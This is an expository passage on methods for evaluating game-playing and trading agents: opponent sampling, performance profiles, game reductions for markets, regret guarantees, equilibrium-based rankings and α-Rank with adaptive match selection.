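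The second term depends only on the total number of games, so for a fixed total, spreading them over more opponents is always better. A single game against each of the hundred opponents gives a standard error of 0.04, less than half that of 1,000 games against ten. With only ten opponents, no number of games could bring the standard error below 0.09.

This conclusion changes when opponents are costly to add. A human expert may charge for the day, and an old program may take a week to get running. If adding an opponent costs c and a game costs g, the best number of games per opponent is

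k = √((s²/S²) × (c/g))

With the variances above, that is about 13 games if adding an opponent takes as many resources as playing 100 games, and 40 if it takes as many as playing 900. *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a set of notes for a statistics course, presents this control over cost and precision as an advantage of two-stage sampling. A few opponents are also enough when the opponents are similar, because S² is then small.

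An evaluator can estimate both variances from a trial run. The variance of results across repeated games within each pairing gives an estimate of s². The variance of the average results across opponents is about S² + s²/k, so subtracting s²/k leaves an estimate of S². The formula assumes that the evaluator fixes the schedule in advance, but choosing the next matches based on early results can save more games.

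Othello researchers have often evaluated players against a single opponent. The Othello League, an online ranking, scored each entrant on 100 games against one standard hand-written player. In *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning*, Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2013) compared several training methods and found that evolutionary methods produced the best players against this opponent. But a method that combined co-evolution with learning from the course of each game did better against a pool of opponents the players had not met before.

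### When most opponents are weak

A random sample of opponents may give an accurate estimate of a score that is of little practical interest. Most randomly generated strategies are poor, and people don't enter them in tournaments. In *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013) drew 500,000 random Othello strategies and measured each one's average score against other random strategies. None reached 80%, while the five training methods in the study produced players that averaged between 80% and 86%. Even a very large random sample would contain hardly any opponents as strong as the player being tested.

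Chong and colleagues had anticipated this problem and proposed a second sample of strong opponents. They ran 20 separate searches, and in each one they drew many random strategies, had them all play each other and kept the one with the highest total payoff. The 20 opponents found this way are less likely to all have the same weakness than the top 20 from a single search.

Scores could depend heavily on whether the opponents were random or strong. In *Generalization and Diversity in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiño and Yao (2009) tested strategies for the four-level prisoner's dilemma against random opponents and against strong ones found through searches of a million strategies each. The best strategies from ordinary co-evolutionary learning won 61.6% of matches against random opponents but only 31.4% against strong ones. Another method gave strategies extra credit for beating opponents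 that few others could beat. Its best strategies won 90.0% against random opponents and 89.5% against strong ones.

They scored eleven versions of the learning procedure against both samples. Seven differed in how they chose which strategies survived, and these ranked in the same order against strong opponents as against random ones. The other four made random changes to strategies more often than the ordinary procedure, and their order changed. One of them came second of the four against random opponents and last against strong ones, although all four won between 16% and 22% of their matches against strong opponents. Either sample would have identified the best method, but the random one greatly overstated how well most methods would do against good players. With only twenty opponents, the choice of opponents alone can give a win rate a standard error of up to 11 points, so the sample cannot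 reliably rank methods that perform similarly.

Strong opponents can raise a strategy's score in games that reward cooperation. When Chong and colleagues measured average payoff in the three-level game, evolved strategies scored higher against opponents found by searching 10,000 strategies than against those found by searching 50 or 100. The larger searches had found players that return cooperation, which benefits both sides.

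### Performance profiles

An evaluator can report a player's results against opponents at every level of strength. Jaśkowski and colleagues introduced this method, called the performance profile, in 2013. They divided opponents into 100 bins by their average score against random players, then computed a player's average result against each bin. Measuring the strength of all 500,000 opponents took a billion games, but other researchers can reuse the collection to evaluate any number of players.

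The profile contains the ordinary average. If p_i(b) is player i's average result against the opponents in bin b, and w_b is the share of the population in that bin, then

v_i = Σ_b w_b p_i(b)

In a random sample, the weight w_b is close to zero for the strongest opponents, so losing to all of them barely changes a player's average. A reader who expects stronger opponents can use the profile to recompute the average with different weights, much as Axelrod did when he enlarged the groups that his representatives represented.

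The 2013 profiles had few or no opponents at the top of the scale, because random draws almost never produce opponents that strong. In *The Performance Profile*, Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2016) instead ran a separate evolutionary search for each opponent, selecting for either strength or weakness. They stopped each search when it produced a player for a bin that still had room. After several days on 60 processor cores, they had 91,727 Othello opponents, with scores from 3% to 97%.

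They used these opponents to compare five ways of training Othello players, all with the same number of games. The players trained against random opponents only, against other evolving players only, or against a mixture. In some versions, the players and their training opponents evolved in separate populations. The table gives each method's average score against random opponents and its score in a tournament among the five methods, over 120 training runs per method.

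| Opponents in training | Score against random opponents | Tournament score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate population and random | 0.866 | 0.510 |
| Random only | 0.862 | 0.474 |
| Same population and random | 0.837 | 0.531 |
| Same population only | 0.800 | 0.497 |
| Separate population only | 0.796 | 0.487 |

The two methods with the highest scores against random opponents had the lowest scores against the strongest bred opponents. One of them, training only against random opponents, is essentially the method that Chong and colleagues introduced in 2012. It tied for first on average score but came last in the tournament, where every opponent was a trained player. Its players had learned to beat the mediocre opponents who make up most of a random sample, which raised their average score.

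The same thing happened in a prisoner's dilemma with nine levels of cooperation, scored by matches won. Players trained against random opponents had the second-highest average score, 0.968, but against the strongest opponents they scored 0.17 to 0.26 lower than players trained by the other four methods.

Breeding opponents could introduce a bias, since evolution may favour certain styles of play. Jaśkowski and colleagues checked this by comparing profiles from bred opponents with profiles from random opponents of the same strength. The profiles differed by at most 0.015 in Othello and by about 0.04 in the prisoner's dilemma. But they could check only the strengths at which random opponents existed, which in Othello were between 0.17 and 0.78. The reversal among the training methods occurs above that range, so there is only indirect evidence that bred opponents are representative there. The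 tournament did not use the bred opponents, so it supports the reversal to some extent.

A profile also treats opponents of equal strength as interchangeable, and sometimes they are not. The standard hand-written player from the Othello League averaged only 0.787 against random opponents, but it overtook some trained players as the opposition got stronger. It even did better against opponents with strengths of 0.90 to 0.96 than against those with strengths of 0.80 to 0.90, so strength against random players was evidently not the only thing that made an opponent difficult for it.

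## Auctions and markets with many traders

In Othello an agent faces one opponent at a time, so a population of 50 policies gives it 50 possible opponents. In a four-player game it faces three co-players at once, and the same 50 policies can form 22,100 different groups of three, counting groups in which two or more players use the same policy. Auctions and markets often have 20 or more participants, and most techniques for handling so many possible groups come from researchers who simulate trading.

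An agent's results against one kind of opponent don't show how it will do in a mixed group or among copies of itself. Kiekintveld (2008), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*, studied programs that ran rival computer manufacturers in a simulated market. All did worse against exact copies of themselves, probably because the copies competed for the same customers and components.

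The population score therefore becomes an average over groups. Suppose the game has N seats and the evaluator fills the other N − 1 by independent draws, choosing policy j with probability w_j. A group g that contains g_j players of each policy j then occurs with probability

P(g) = (N − 1)! × Π_j (w_j^(g_j) / g_j!)

and agent i's population score is

v_i = Σ_g P(g) u_i(g)

where u_i(g) is the agent's average payoff in group g.

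An evaluator who wants only this score can draw groups at random, and needs no more draws than with single opponents. But people who study markets usually want to find an equilibrium, and they don't know in advance which mixture of strategies it will contain. They therefore need each strategy's payoff under many different weights, and so need u_i(g) for a wide range of groups.

### How fast the profiles multiply

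If all players have the same strategies available and are otherwise interchangeable, a profile only has to specify how many players use each strategy. With N players and k strategies, the number of profiles is the binomial coefficient

C(N + k − 1, N)

A symmetric game with 15 players and 15 strategies has more than 77 million distinct profiles. At one second per profile, simulating each one once would take over two years.

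Many early studies examined the continuous double auction, the format most stock exchanges use. Buyers and sellers can post offers at any time, and a trade takes place whenever a buyer offers at least what a seller asks. How aggressively a trader should bid depends on how the others bid, and the interactions are too complicated to solve analytically. In 2002 William Walsh and colleagues simulated a market of 20 traders who chose among three trading strategies. *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction* (Wiedenbeck and Wellman, 2012) counts 231 profiles in that study and notes that a fourth strategy would have added another 1,540.

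Later researchers found ways to reduce the number of profiles they had to simulate. Vytelingum and colleagues studied three strategies in a market of ten buyers and ten sellers. They analysed two strategies at a time, which took 121 profiles per pair, whereas analysing all three together would have taken 4,356. Tesauro and Bredin simulated up to 44 traders, but only in markets split evenly between two strategies. Schvartzman and Wellman covered 14 strategies in a market of 16 traders, which has 68 million profiles. They simulated 2,380 of them by treating the market as a four-player game.

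### Letting one player stand for several

Schvartzman and Wellman's method, hierarchical reduction, divides the N traders into n equal blocs and requires all traders in a bloc to use the same strategy. If 25 traders form five blocs, a reduced profile in which two players use strategy A, one uses B and two use C corresponds to a market with ten A traders, five B traders and ten C traders. The analyst simulates that market and uses its payoffs in the five-player game. With five strategies, the number of profiles falls from 23,751 to 126.

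The method relies on payoffs changing gradually as traders switch strategies, so that markets with ten and with fifteen A traders are a fair guide to those in between. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, used it to compare six entries from the 2005 Trading Agent Competition. In the competition's Supply Chain Management game, six programs buy components, assemble computers and bid for customers over 220 simulated days. A single game took an hour on seven processors, and they wanted at least 28 games per profile, so the full table of 462 profiles would have needed about 91,000 processor-hours. By assigning strategies to pairs of manufacturers, they cut this to 56 profiles and about 11,000 processor-hours. They had not checked how accurate the reduction was in this game.

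Hierarchical reduction can misidentify equilibria. In an equilibrium, no single trader gains by switching strategies, but the reduced game only shows what happens when a whole bloc switches together. Wiedenbeck and Wellman illustrate the difference with agents who can pay to build links in a network and who all benefit if the network is well connected. If links are expensive, there may be an equilibrium in which nobody builds any, since one agent's links would achieve little. The reduced game would miss this equilibrium, because a bloc of five might build enough links to make the effort worthwhile. The reduced game can also have a false equilibrium in which everyone contributes because the network would collapse if a whole bloc stopped. In the real game, one agent could stop paying and still benefit from the network.

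Another method, twins reduction, does capture what a single trader gains by switching strategies. It reduces the game to two players, and each player's payoff is what one trader would earn if all the others used the other player's strategy. A market of 25 traders with five strategies then needs only 25 profiles. However, the other 24 traders always share one strategy, so the reduced game omits every market where three or more strategies are in use.

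### Deviation-preserving reduction

Wiedenbeck and Wellman's deviation-preserving reduction combines the two ideas. Each player treats itself as a single trader and each of the other n − 1 players as an equal share of the remaining N − 1 traders. When 25 traders are reduced to four players, each of a player's three opponents stands for 24/3 = 8 traders.

Suppose that in the four-player game, two players use strategy A, one uses B and one uses C. The payoffs to the three strategies come from three different markets:

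| Payoff needed | The player's three opponents | Market to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | A, B, C | 9 A, 8 B, 8 C |
| Strategy B | A, A, C | 16 A, 1 B, 8 C |
| Strategy C | A, A, B | 16 A, 8 B, 1 C |

In the first row, the player is an A trader and its opponents are eight traders of each kind, so the market has nine A traders. The analyst simulates each market and records the payoff to the strategy in the first column.

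Five strategies can fill three opposing seats in C(7, 3) = 35 ways, and the player can respond to each with any of the five strategies, so the analyst has to simulate 5 × 35 = 175 markets. That is less than 1% of the 23,751 in the full game.

Everyone using the same strategy is an equilibrium in the reduced game exactly when it is one in the full game. To check such a profile, the analyst compares what a trader earns when all 25 use A to what one trader earns by switching to B while the other 24 keep using A. The simulations measure both payoffs directly, so the reduction adds no error.

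The reduced game is less exact for equilibria in which players randomise, because the blocs exaggerate how much the market varies. If 24 traders each choose A or B independently with equal probability, they all make the same choice about once in eight million times, whereas three blocs do so one time in four. The average number of A traders is the same in both cases, but its variance is eight times as large with blocs. The extra variance doesn't affect a strategy's expected payoff if the payoff is linear in the number of A traders. If it isn't, for example because profits collapse once more than half the market is undercutting, the reduced game can give the wrong expected payoff. It also cannot represent five strategies in use at once, since it has only four players.

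### How accurate the reduced games were

To measure the errors, Wiedenbeck and Wellman needed games small enough to solve in full. Most had 12 agents and six strategies, which gives 6,188 profiles. They generated 250 games of each of three types. In congestion games, agents choose among facilities that become less valuable as more agents use them. In local-effect games, an action's payoff depends on how many agents choose it or a neighbouring action. In the third type, simulated credit networks, agents extend credit to each other so they can trade, but borrowers may default.

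The two methods can be compared using the same number of profiles, because a three-player deviation-preserving reduction of these games and a four-player hierarchical reduction both need 126. The table gives the average number of strategies, out of six, that were in the equilibrium of either the reduced game or the full game but not both. It also gives the distance between the two equilibria's probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and at most 1.41.

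| Type of game | Strategies that differ, hierarchical | Strategies that differ, deviation-preserving | Distance, hierarchical | Distance, deviation-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 1.05 | 0.17 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Local effect | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Credit network | 3.72 | 1.64 | 0.860 | 0.690 |

In the first two types of game, the deviation-preserving reduction usually found the right strategies in nearly the right proportions using 2% of the profiles. Both methods did badly on credit networks. With six players, the hierarchical reduction came closer than the deviation-preserving one, at a distance of 0.467 against 0.564, although it needed less than a third as many profiles. Wiedenbeck and Wellman compared one equilibrium per game, so if a credit network has several equilibria, some of this distance may reflect a different equilibrium rather than a wrong one.

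Their main measure, the regret in the full game of each reduced game's equilibrium, avoids this problem because it is low for any profile close to some equilibrium. For every hierarchical reduction, including those of credit networks, there was a deviation-preserving reduction that had lower regret and used fewer profiles, though a few of the differences were not statistically significant.

Very small reduced games can also lead analysts to discard good strategies. Analysts often simplify a game by removing dominated strategies, meaning those for which some alternative is at least as good whatever the other players do. The full credit-network games had no dominated strategies, but many strategies looked dominated in the twins reduction because it left out the markets where they were useful. This problem almost entirely disappeared when the reduced game had four players.

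These tests cover games of moderate size, plus some congestion games with 100 agents but only two strategies. A credit network with 60 agents and six strategies would have over eight million profiles, so nobody could check a reduction of it the same way. Wiedenbeck and Wellman assume that methods that do consistently better on medium-sized games will also do better on large ones.

### Choosing which profiles to simulate

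Even a reduced game may take too much computation to simulate in full, but an equilibrium often involves only a few of the strategies. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (Wellman, Kim and Duong, 2013) describes a procedure that takes advantage of this. The paper uses it to study whether computers on a network would follow a security protocol, but the procedure applies equally to traders in a market.

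The analyst first simulates every profile for a small set of strategies and solves that smaller game, treating each solution as a candidate. The analyst then simulates one player switching to a strategy outside the set. If a switch gains more than a chosen threshold, the candidate is refuted, and the analyst adds the most profitable alternative to the set and solves the larger game. Otherwise, the candidate is confirmed, at least for the strategies under consideration. Wellman, Kim and Duong required more simulations per profile to confirm a candidate than to propose one, so that a lucky early estimate would not be enough to confirm it.

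Suppose the analyst of the market with 25 traders and five strategies begins with strategies A and B. There are 26 profiles in which everyone uses one of the two. A trader who switches to one of the other three strategies can face 25 different combinations of A and B traders, which adds 75 profiles across the three. If the first candidate passes, 101 of the 23,751 profiles are enough to confirm it. With the four-player reduction, the same check needs 20 of the 175 profiles. In the worst case, every candidate fails and the analyst has to simulate every profile.

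This finds one or a few equilibria, but there may be others among the profiles nobody simulated. It also leaves most of the payoff table empty, so it helps little if someone later wants scores under different weights.

### Learning the payoffs

Another approach is to simulate a sample of profiles, fit a model to the results and use it to predict the rest. An early version fitted a linear regression to randomly chosen profiles. When Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested it on local-effect games, the regret of its equilibria was about ten times that of the other methods. The payoffs were not linear, and the regression had to predict cases where nearly everyone uses the same strategy, which random profiles hardly ever include.

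Neural networks can fit more complicated payoffs. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (Gatchel and Wellman, 2026) applies them to an auction in which five advertisers bid for four slots beside search results. After seeing the provisional outcome, the advertisers try to revise their bids, but each revision has some chance of arriving too late. The publisher sets a reserve price, the minimum a bid must reach after an adjustment for the advertiser's quality. With ten bidding strategies, there are 2,002 profiles for each reserve price. Gatchel and Wellman wanted to examine 300 reserve prices, so there were about 600,000 profiles.

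To produce one training example, they picked a reserve price and a mixture of strategies, drew four opponents from the mixture, and simulated a fifth bidder's payoff from each of the ten strategies. They trained two kinds of network on many such examples to predict all ten payoffs for any mixture and reserve price. One kind predicted a bidder's average payoff directly. The other also took the bidder's own quality score and valuation of a click as inputs, and they averaged its predictions over thousands of randomly drawn bidders.

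They then searched for equilibria in the predicted payoffs using replicator dynamics, which starts from some mixture of strategies and repeatedly increases the share of those predicted to earn more than average. If the resulting mixture's predicted regret was at most 0.01, they ran new simulations to check whether its true regret was also that low. The training data covered reserve prices up to 8, and the tests went up to 15. The table shows averages over six networks of each kind.

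| | Predicts average payoff | Uses the bidder's quality and valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates rejected, reserve prices up to 8 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Candidates rejected, reserve prices above 8 | 43.7% | 1.9% |
| Reserve prices above 8 with no confirmed equilibrium (of 140) | 69 | 2 |

Both kinds were reliable within the range of the training data. Beyond it, the first kind failed on about half of the reserve prices, while the second hardly got worse. At high reserve prices, only bidders with a high valuation and quality can take part, and the second kind had apparently learned this relationship from the lower prices. This advantage depended on training over a wide enough range. When Gatchel and Wellman trained on reserve prices up to only 4 or 5, the two kinds extrapolated about equally well.

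The difference mattered for finding the reserve price that earns the publisher the most. The second kind of network showed revenue levelling off at its highest for reserve prices between about 6 and 8. With the first kind alone, the gaps would have left another peak possible around 11.

The search selects only candidates for which the network predicts low regret, so the analyst needs the new simulations to tell the good candidates from the 44% that failed.

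### A guarantee for estimated payoffs

The payoffs in an empirical game contain errors, whether an analyst simulates every profile or predicts some of them. If no error is larger than ε, an equilibrium of the empirical game has a regret of at most 2ε in the game with the same strategies and exact payoffs. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof.

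Let u be a player's true payoff and û the estimate, and suppose the player considers switching from its equilibrium strategy s to another strategy s′ while everyone else stays put. Then

u(s′) ≤ û(s′) + ε ≤ û(s) + ε ≤ u(s) + 2ε

The first and last steps hold because no estimate is off by more than ε. The middle step holds because s is a best response according to the estimates. The player can therefore gain at most 2ε. The same bound holds when players randomise, because the average of errors no larger than ε is also no larger than ε.

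Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, show that, conversely, every true equilibrium has a regret of at most 2ε in the empirical game. An analyst who keeps all profiles with an estimated regret of at most 2ε will therefore not miss any equilibrium, and every profile kept will have a true regret of at most 4ε.

The number of simulations this requires follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If the table has K payoffs, each simulated payoff lies within a range of width c, and the analyst accepts a probability δ that at least one estimate is off by more than ε, then the number of simulations per profile must be at least

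m = (c²/(2ε²)) × ln(2K/δ)

The number of payoffs appears only inside the logarithm, so a larger table needs only slightly more simulations per profile. Its main cost is the number of profiles. For the market with 25 traders and five strategies, an error of at most 5% of the payoff range with 95% confidence requires:

| | Payoffs to estimate | Profiles | Simulations per profile | Total simulations |
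|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 traders | 102,375 | 23,751 | 3,046 | 72 million |
| Reduced to four players | 175 | 175 | 1,771 | 310,000 |

The reduction cuts the work by a factor of more than 200, but the guarantee then applies only to the four-player game. It covers random error in the simulations but not any error the reduction introduces.

The guarantees are often weak for the number of games that researchers can run. Tuyls and colleagues applied theirs to three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, which had played each other between 63 and 133 times per pairing. They could conclude with 78% confidence that the strongest version was an equilibrium with ε = 0.15, so switching to another version could still raise the chance of winning by 30 percentage points. They also studied a simplified form of poker with three strategies per player, using 100 games for each combination. A hand can win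 or lose up to 13 chips, and they calculated that an ε of 0.05 chips with 95% confidence would take 886,000 games per combination. (The formula printed in their paper omits a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, but this figure includes it.) With 100 games, the same inequality guarantees only that no player could gain more than about 9.4 chips a hand by switching.

In the supply-chain game, where each simulation takes seven processor-hours, the guarantee is almost useless because, with 28 games per profile, it only limits regret to about 78% of the range of possible profits. Jordan and colleagues instead used ordinary significance tests and reduced noise by adjusting each game's results for customer demand. Demand explained 35% of the variation in average profit across games in the 2005 tournament and 46% in the 2006 tournament.

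Areyan Viqueira and colleagues found two ways to use simulations more efficiently. The first is to replace Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the largest variance possible for a given payoff range, with one that accounts for how much payoffs actually vary. The second is to simulate in rounds and stop sampling strategies once the results show that they cannot be part of an equilibrium.

They tested both on artificial games with payoffs between −10 and 10. In two-player zero-sum games with 30 strategies per player, a fixed sample needed 28.4 million simulated payoffs to guarantee an error of at most 0.125. Dropping strategies along the way reduced this to 16.9 million. With only five strategies per player, there was little to drop, and the repeated rounds raised the total from 0.54 million to 0.94 million. Dropping strategies also didn't reduce the total in a game where two players decide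 when to grab a dollar, because many profiles have identical payoffs and few strategies can be ruled out.

Accounting for the variance made a larger difference. In one comparison on the 30-strategy games, the version with Hoeffding's inequality reached a guaranteed error of 0.17 after 5.0 million simulated payoffs, while the version that used the variance reached 0.01 after 3.5 million. Such a method helps most when the random noise is small compared with the range of payoffs, as it was in these games.

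### Strategies that nobody simulated

The 2ε guarantee applies only to the strategies in the empirical game, and running more simulations of those strategies does not extend it to others. Kiekintveld found an equilibrium among agents from the 2005 supply-chain tournament and then introduced three of the best agents from 2006. Under the 2005 rules, a player who switched to one of the newcomers gained between 4.2 and 5.3 million dollars of simulated profit. For comparison, the winner of the 2005 final had averaged 4.7 million.

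If a profile is not an equilibrium in the smaller game, it is not one in the larger game either, because the profitable switch is still available. But an equilibrium of the smaller game might stop being one when more strategies are added. In the reverse experiment, Kiekintveld introduced 2005 agents into the equilibrium of 2006 agents and none of them gained, which is some evidence that the 2006 equilibrium was more robust.

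Gatchel and Wellman built new strategies by combining the ten they already had, without running a new tournament. They divided bidders into five equally likely groups according to valuation and quality, and used their network to find the best strategy for each group. A bidder who followed the combined strategy gained more than the 0.01 they had allowed, so equilibria that had passed the simulation check with the original ten strategies failed once the combined strategy was available. Finding it took no additional simulations, but adding it to the game and solving again would require more.

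### Ranking agents by regret at equilibrium

Developers must choose competitors to test a new trading agent against. Some used the simple agents that came with the supply-chain game, and others picked four entries from earlier tournaments. Jordan and colleagues argue for an equilibrium mixture because they consider a stable combination of strategies a more plausible environment than an arbitrary one. The evaluator chooses the other agents according to the equilibrium probabilities and measures the new agent's NE-regret, which is how much less it earns than the equilibrium strategies.

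It also takes fewer simulations than a complete comparison. Kiekintveld ranked eleven agents from 2005 and 2006 this way. A three-player game with all eleven would have 286 profiles. He started with five agents from 2006, which took 35 profiles, and found an equilibrium that used three of them: TacTex with probability 0.25, PhantAgent with 0.19 and the semi-final version of Deep Maize with 0.56. These three can fill the other two seats in six ways, so each of the remaining six agents needed only six more profiles. The total was 71 profiles, about a quarter of the 286.

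The results for the four agents that had played in the 2005 final were very different from their tournament scores:

| 2005 agent | Average profit in the 2005 final ($ million) | Regret against the 2006 equilibrium ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| TacTex | 4.74 | 5.96 |
| Mertacor | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Deep Maize | −0.22 | 3.18 |
| MinneTAC | −0.31 | 1.23 |

TacTex had won the final by more than four million dollars, but it came last of the eleven agents against the 2006 equilibrium. Mertacor came fourth, ahead of three of the 2006 agents.

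Much of this reversal probably comes from the change of opponents. The equilibrium that Kiekintveld found for 2005 agents included TacTex with probability 0.17 and Mertacor with probability 0.43. All strategies used in an equilibrium earn the same expected payoff, so both had zero regret and the method would have ranked them equally. TacTex fell behind only when it faced the stronger agents of the following year.

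The simulations also put TacTex at a disadvantage because each game started afresh, whereas in the tournament it could adapt from one game to the next. Every agent also always competed with a copy of itself, because the reduction assigns strategies to pairs of manufacturers. Kiekintveld notes that entrants had little reason to prepare for this, but he considers it a fair test in one respect, since a successful agent will attract imitators.

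An equilibrium ranking also depends on which equilibrium the analyst finds. Kiekintveld searched extensively and found only one equilibrium in which all players use the same mixture, but could not rule out others. If a game has several equilibria, an agent may have zero regret in one and a large regret in another.

For the 2006 agents, the ranking mostly agreed with the tournament, but it suggested that Kiekintveld's team had made a mistake. Between the semi-final and the final, the team changed how Deep Maize bought components at the start of the game, based on guesses about how the other finalists would play. Against the equilibrium, the new version earned about a million dollars less than the old one. Most of the other finalists' programs became available only after the tournament, but Kiekintveld thinks simulations with older agents might have prevented the error.

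## Choosing which matches to play when ranking agents

Evaluators ranking a fixed group of agents can save matches by playing some pairings less often than others, or not at all. Game Arena's organisers played every pairing equally often, although the lopsided ones needed far fewer games. How much an evaluator can skip depends on the ranking method. Much of the research concerns α-Rank, which is based on who beats whom but not by how much.

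### α-Rank and the response graph

Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced α-Rank in 2019. The method models a population in which everybody uses the same agent and somebody occasionally tries a different one. If the new agent beats the current one, the whole population switches to it. The possible switches form the response graph, which has a node for each agent and an arrow from each agent to every agent that beats it. α-Rank follows the arrows at random for a long time and scores each agent by the share of time spent at its node.

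*Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) uses a simple version of this process. At each step, the process picks one of the other agents at random. It moves to that agent with probability 1 − ε if that agent beats the current one, ½ if the two are tied, and ε if that agent loses. The tiny number ε keeps the process from getting stuck. The parameter α controls how strongly the process favours better agents. In this version α is infinite, so a slight advantage has the same effect as a large one.

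One of their examples has two good agents and two bad ones. The good agents always beat the bad ones, the second good agent beats the first in 55% of games, and the bad agents are tied. α-Rank's process soon moves from either bad agent to a good one. It also moves from the first good agent to the second, which it almost never leaves. The second good agent therefore gets a score of 1 and the other three get 0. With equal weights, and counting games against copies of themselves, the two good agents' average win rates are much closer, at 76% for the second and 74% for the first. Which of the two scores 1 depends only on which wins more of their games against each other.

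α-Rank can also handle cycles, since the process goes round them. In rock-paper-scissors it spends a third of its time at each move.

The general version covers games with more than two players or with different roles. Each node is a profile, and an arrow connects two profiles that differ in one player's strategy, pointing to the one where that player gets a higher payoff. With two roles and ten agents per role, there are 100 profiles and 900 arrows, and each arrow shows which of two agents does better against a third. Ranking the same ten agents as a single population takes only 45 arrows, one for each pairing.

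### Why near-ties are expensive

To find the direction of an arrow, the evaluator has to tell a win rate from 50%. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a win rate to within d of its true value with 95% confidence takes

n = ln(40)/(2d²) ≈ 1.84/d²

games. If an agent wins 60% of its games against another, d is 0.1 and the evaluator needs about 185 games. If it wins 51%, the evaluator needs about 18,400. If it always wins, eight are enough.

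These numbers are for an evaluator who knows the size of the gap and goes by which agent won more games. An evaluator who waits for a confidence interval that excludes 50% will often need more games, because the observed win rate may be closer to 50% than the true win rate is.

Suppose ten agents form 45 pairings, and the better agent wins 60% of games in 44 of them and 51% in the other. Finding the better agent in every pairing takes about 26,600 games, 69% of them in the close pairing. Playing the 18,400 games that the close pairing needs in every pairing would take 830,000.

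*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) gives a guarantee for such fixed schedules. Every arrow points the right way if each estimated payoff is off by less than Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest gap between two payoffs that the method compares. The formula for estimated payoffs in auctions, with a permitted error of Δ/2, therefore gives the number of games per profile. For ten agents in each of two roles, a Δ of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 1,800 games per profile and 180,000 in all. With a Δ of 1 point, the total is 18 million. The evaluator also has to know Δ before playing, which is rarely possible.

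### Stopping when an arrow is settled

Rowland and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm, ResponseGraphUCB, that does not need to know the gaps:

1. List every pair of profiles that an arrow connects.
2. Choose a profile from a pair on the list, play one game and update the average payoffs and their confidence intervals.
3. Remove a pair from the list when the two intervals no longer overlap, since the direction of its arrow is then settled.
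4. Stop when the list is empty, and compute α-Rank from the estimated payoffs.

The algorithm checks its intervals after every game, so a lucky run has many chances to cause an error. To allow for this, it uses wider intervals than a single check would need. With suitable intervals, all the arrows are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of error that the evaluator accepts. The number of games still grows roughly with 1/Δ². The guarantee excludes exact ties, for which the algorithm might never stop.

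The evaluator can choose the next profile in several ways, such as picking one at random, favouring profiles that appear in many unsettled pairs, or favouring those with the fewest games. Most of the reported results come from picking an unsettled pair at random and playing its two profiles until it is settled.

Rowland and colleagues tested the algorithm on payoff tables that they treated as the truth, drawing wins and losses at random with the probabilities in the table. They used three kinds of game:

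- The Bernoulli games were random two-player games in which they had ruled out payoffs very close to 50%.
- The soccer game used a published table of results among ten agents that had learned to play simulated soccer.
- The third game was Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker, with three players and three agents for each.

In the Bernoulli games, the algorithm needed fewer games with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are designed for win-or-loss results, than with Hoeffding intervals. Treating a pair as settled while its intervals still overlapped slightly saved many more games. This took roughly a tenth as many games and got few arrows wrong, but it gives up the guarantee.

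In soccer, there were 900 arrows to settle and a limit of 100,000 games. The versions that required intervals to separate completely always reached the limit. Demanding more certainty could also produce more errors, because with a very small δ the algorithm used most of its games on a few close pairs and hardly played the others, so many of the remaining arrows pointed the wrong way. An evaluator with a fixed number of games may therefore do better with a less strict standard for each arrow.

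Rankings varied more between runs in poker than in soccer. Rowland and colleagues suggest this is because more of the payoff gaps in poker were close to zero. In separate tests with finite α and the same number of games for every profile, a reasonably accurate ranking took on the order of 1,000 games per profile in both soccer and poker.

Knowing that a game is symmetric can greatly reduce the number of matches needed. In a small example with two strategies, the algorithm took 244 matches when it treated all four profiles as unknown, but only 20 when it could assume that a strategy wins half its matches against itself and that one player's win is the other's loss. This was a single run, but the same assumptions hold for most two-player contests.

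If the budget runs out with some arrows unsettled, the evaluator can still report a range for each agent's score. Thirty unsettled arrows allow about a billion response graphs, too many to check one at a time. An agent's score is the reciprocal of the average time the process takes to return to it, so its highest possible score corresponds to the shortest average return time and its lowest to the longest. Rowland and colleagues show that standard shortest-path methods can find both times without listing the graphs.

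### Playing only the matches that affect the ranking

Many arrows have no effect on the final ranking. In the example with two good and two bad agents, both bad agents score 0 whichever of them is better. ResponseGraphUCB still divides its games between the good pair and the bad pair. It can never determine which bad agent is better, because the two are exactly tied.

Rashid and colleagues choose matches by how much they are likely to reveal about the ranking. Their algorithm starts with a probability distribution over possible payoff tables. Drawing many tables from it and computing α-Rank for each gives a distribution over rankings, whose uncertainty they measure by its entropy:

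H = −Σ_r p(r) log₂ p(r)

where p(r) is the probability of ranking r. Two equally likely rankings have an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them has a probability of 90%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. For each possible match, the algorithm simulates results, updates the distribution and calculates the average entropy that would remain. It then plays the match for which this is lowest. A match between the two good agents could reduce the entropy considerably, while a match between the two bad ones would leave it unchanged.

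With four agents, the method concentrated its games on the two good ones, as intended. It reached the correct ranking only slightly faster than ResponseGraphUCB but clearly faster than sampling all entries equally. A larger example had three good agents and five bad ones. The good agents formed a cycle in which each won 55% of its games against one of the others. These three pairings determine the ranking. If an evaluator identifies the stronger agent in all three, each good agent scores one third, but if it gets any one wrong, there is no cycle and a single agent scores 1.

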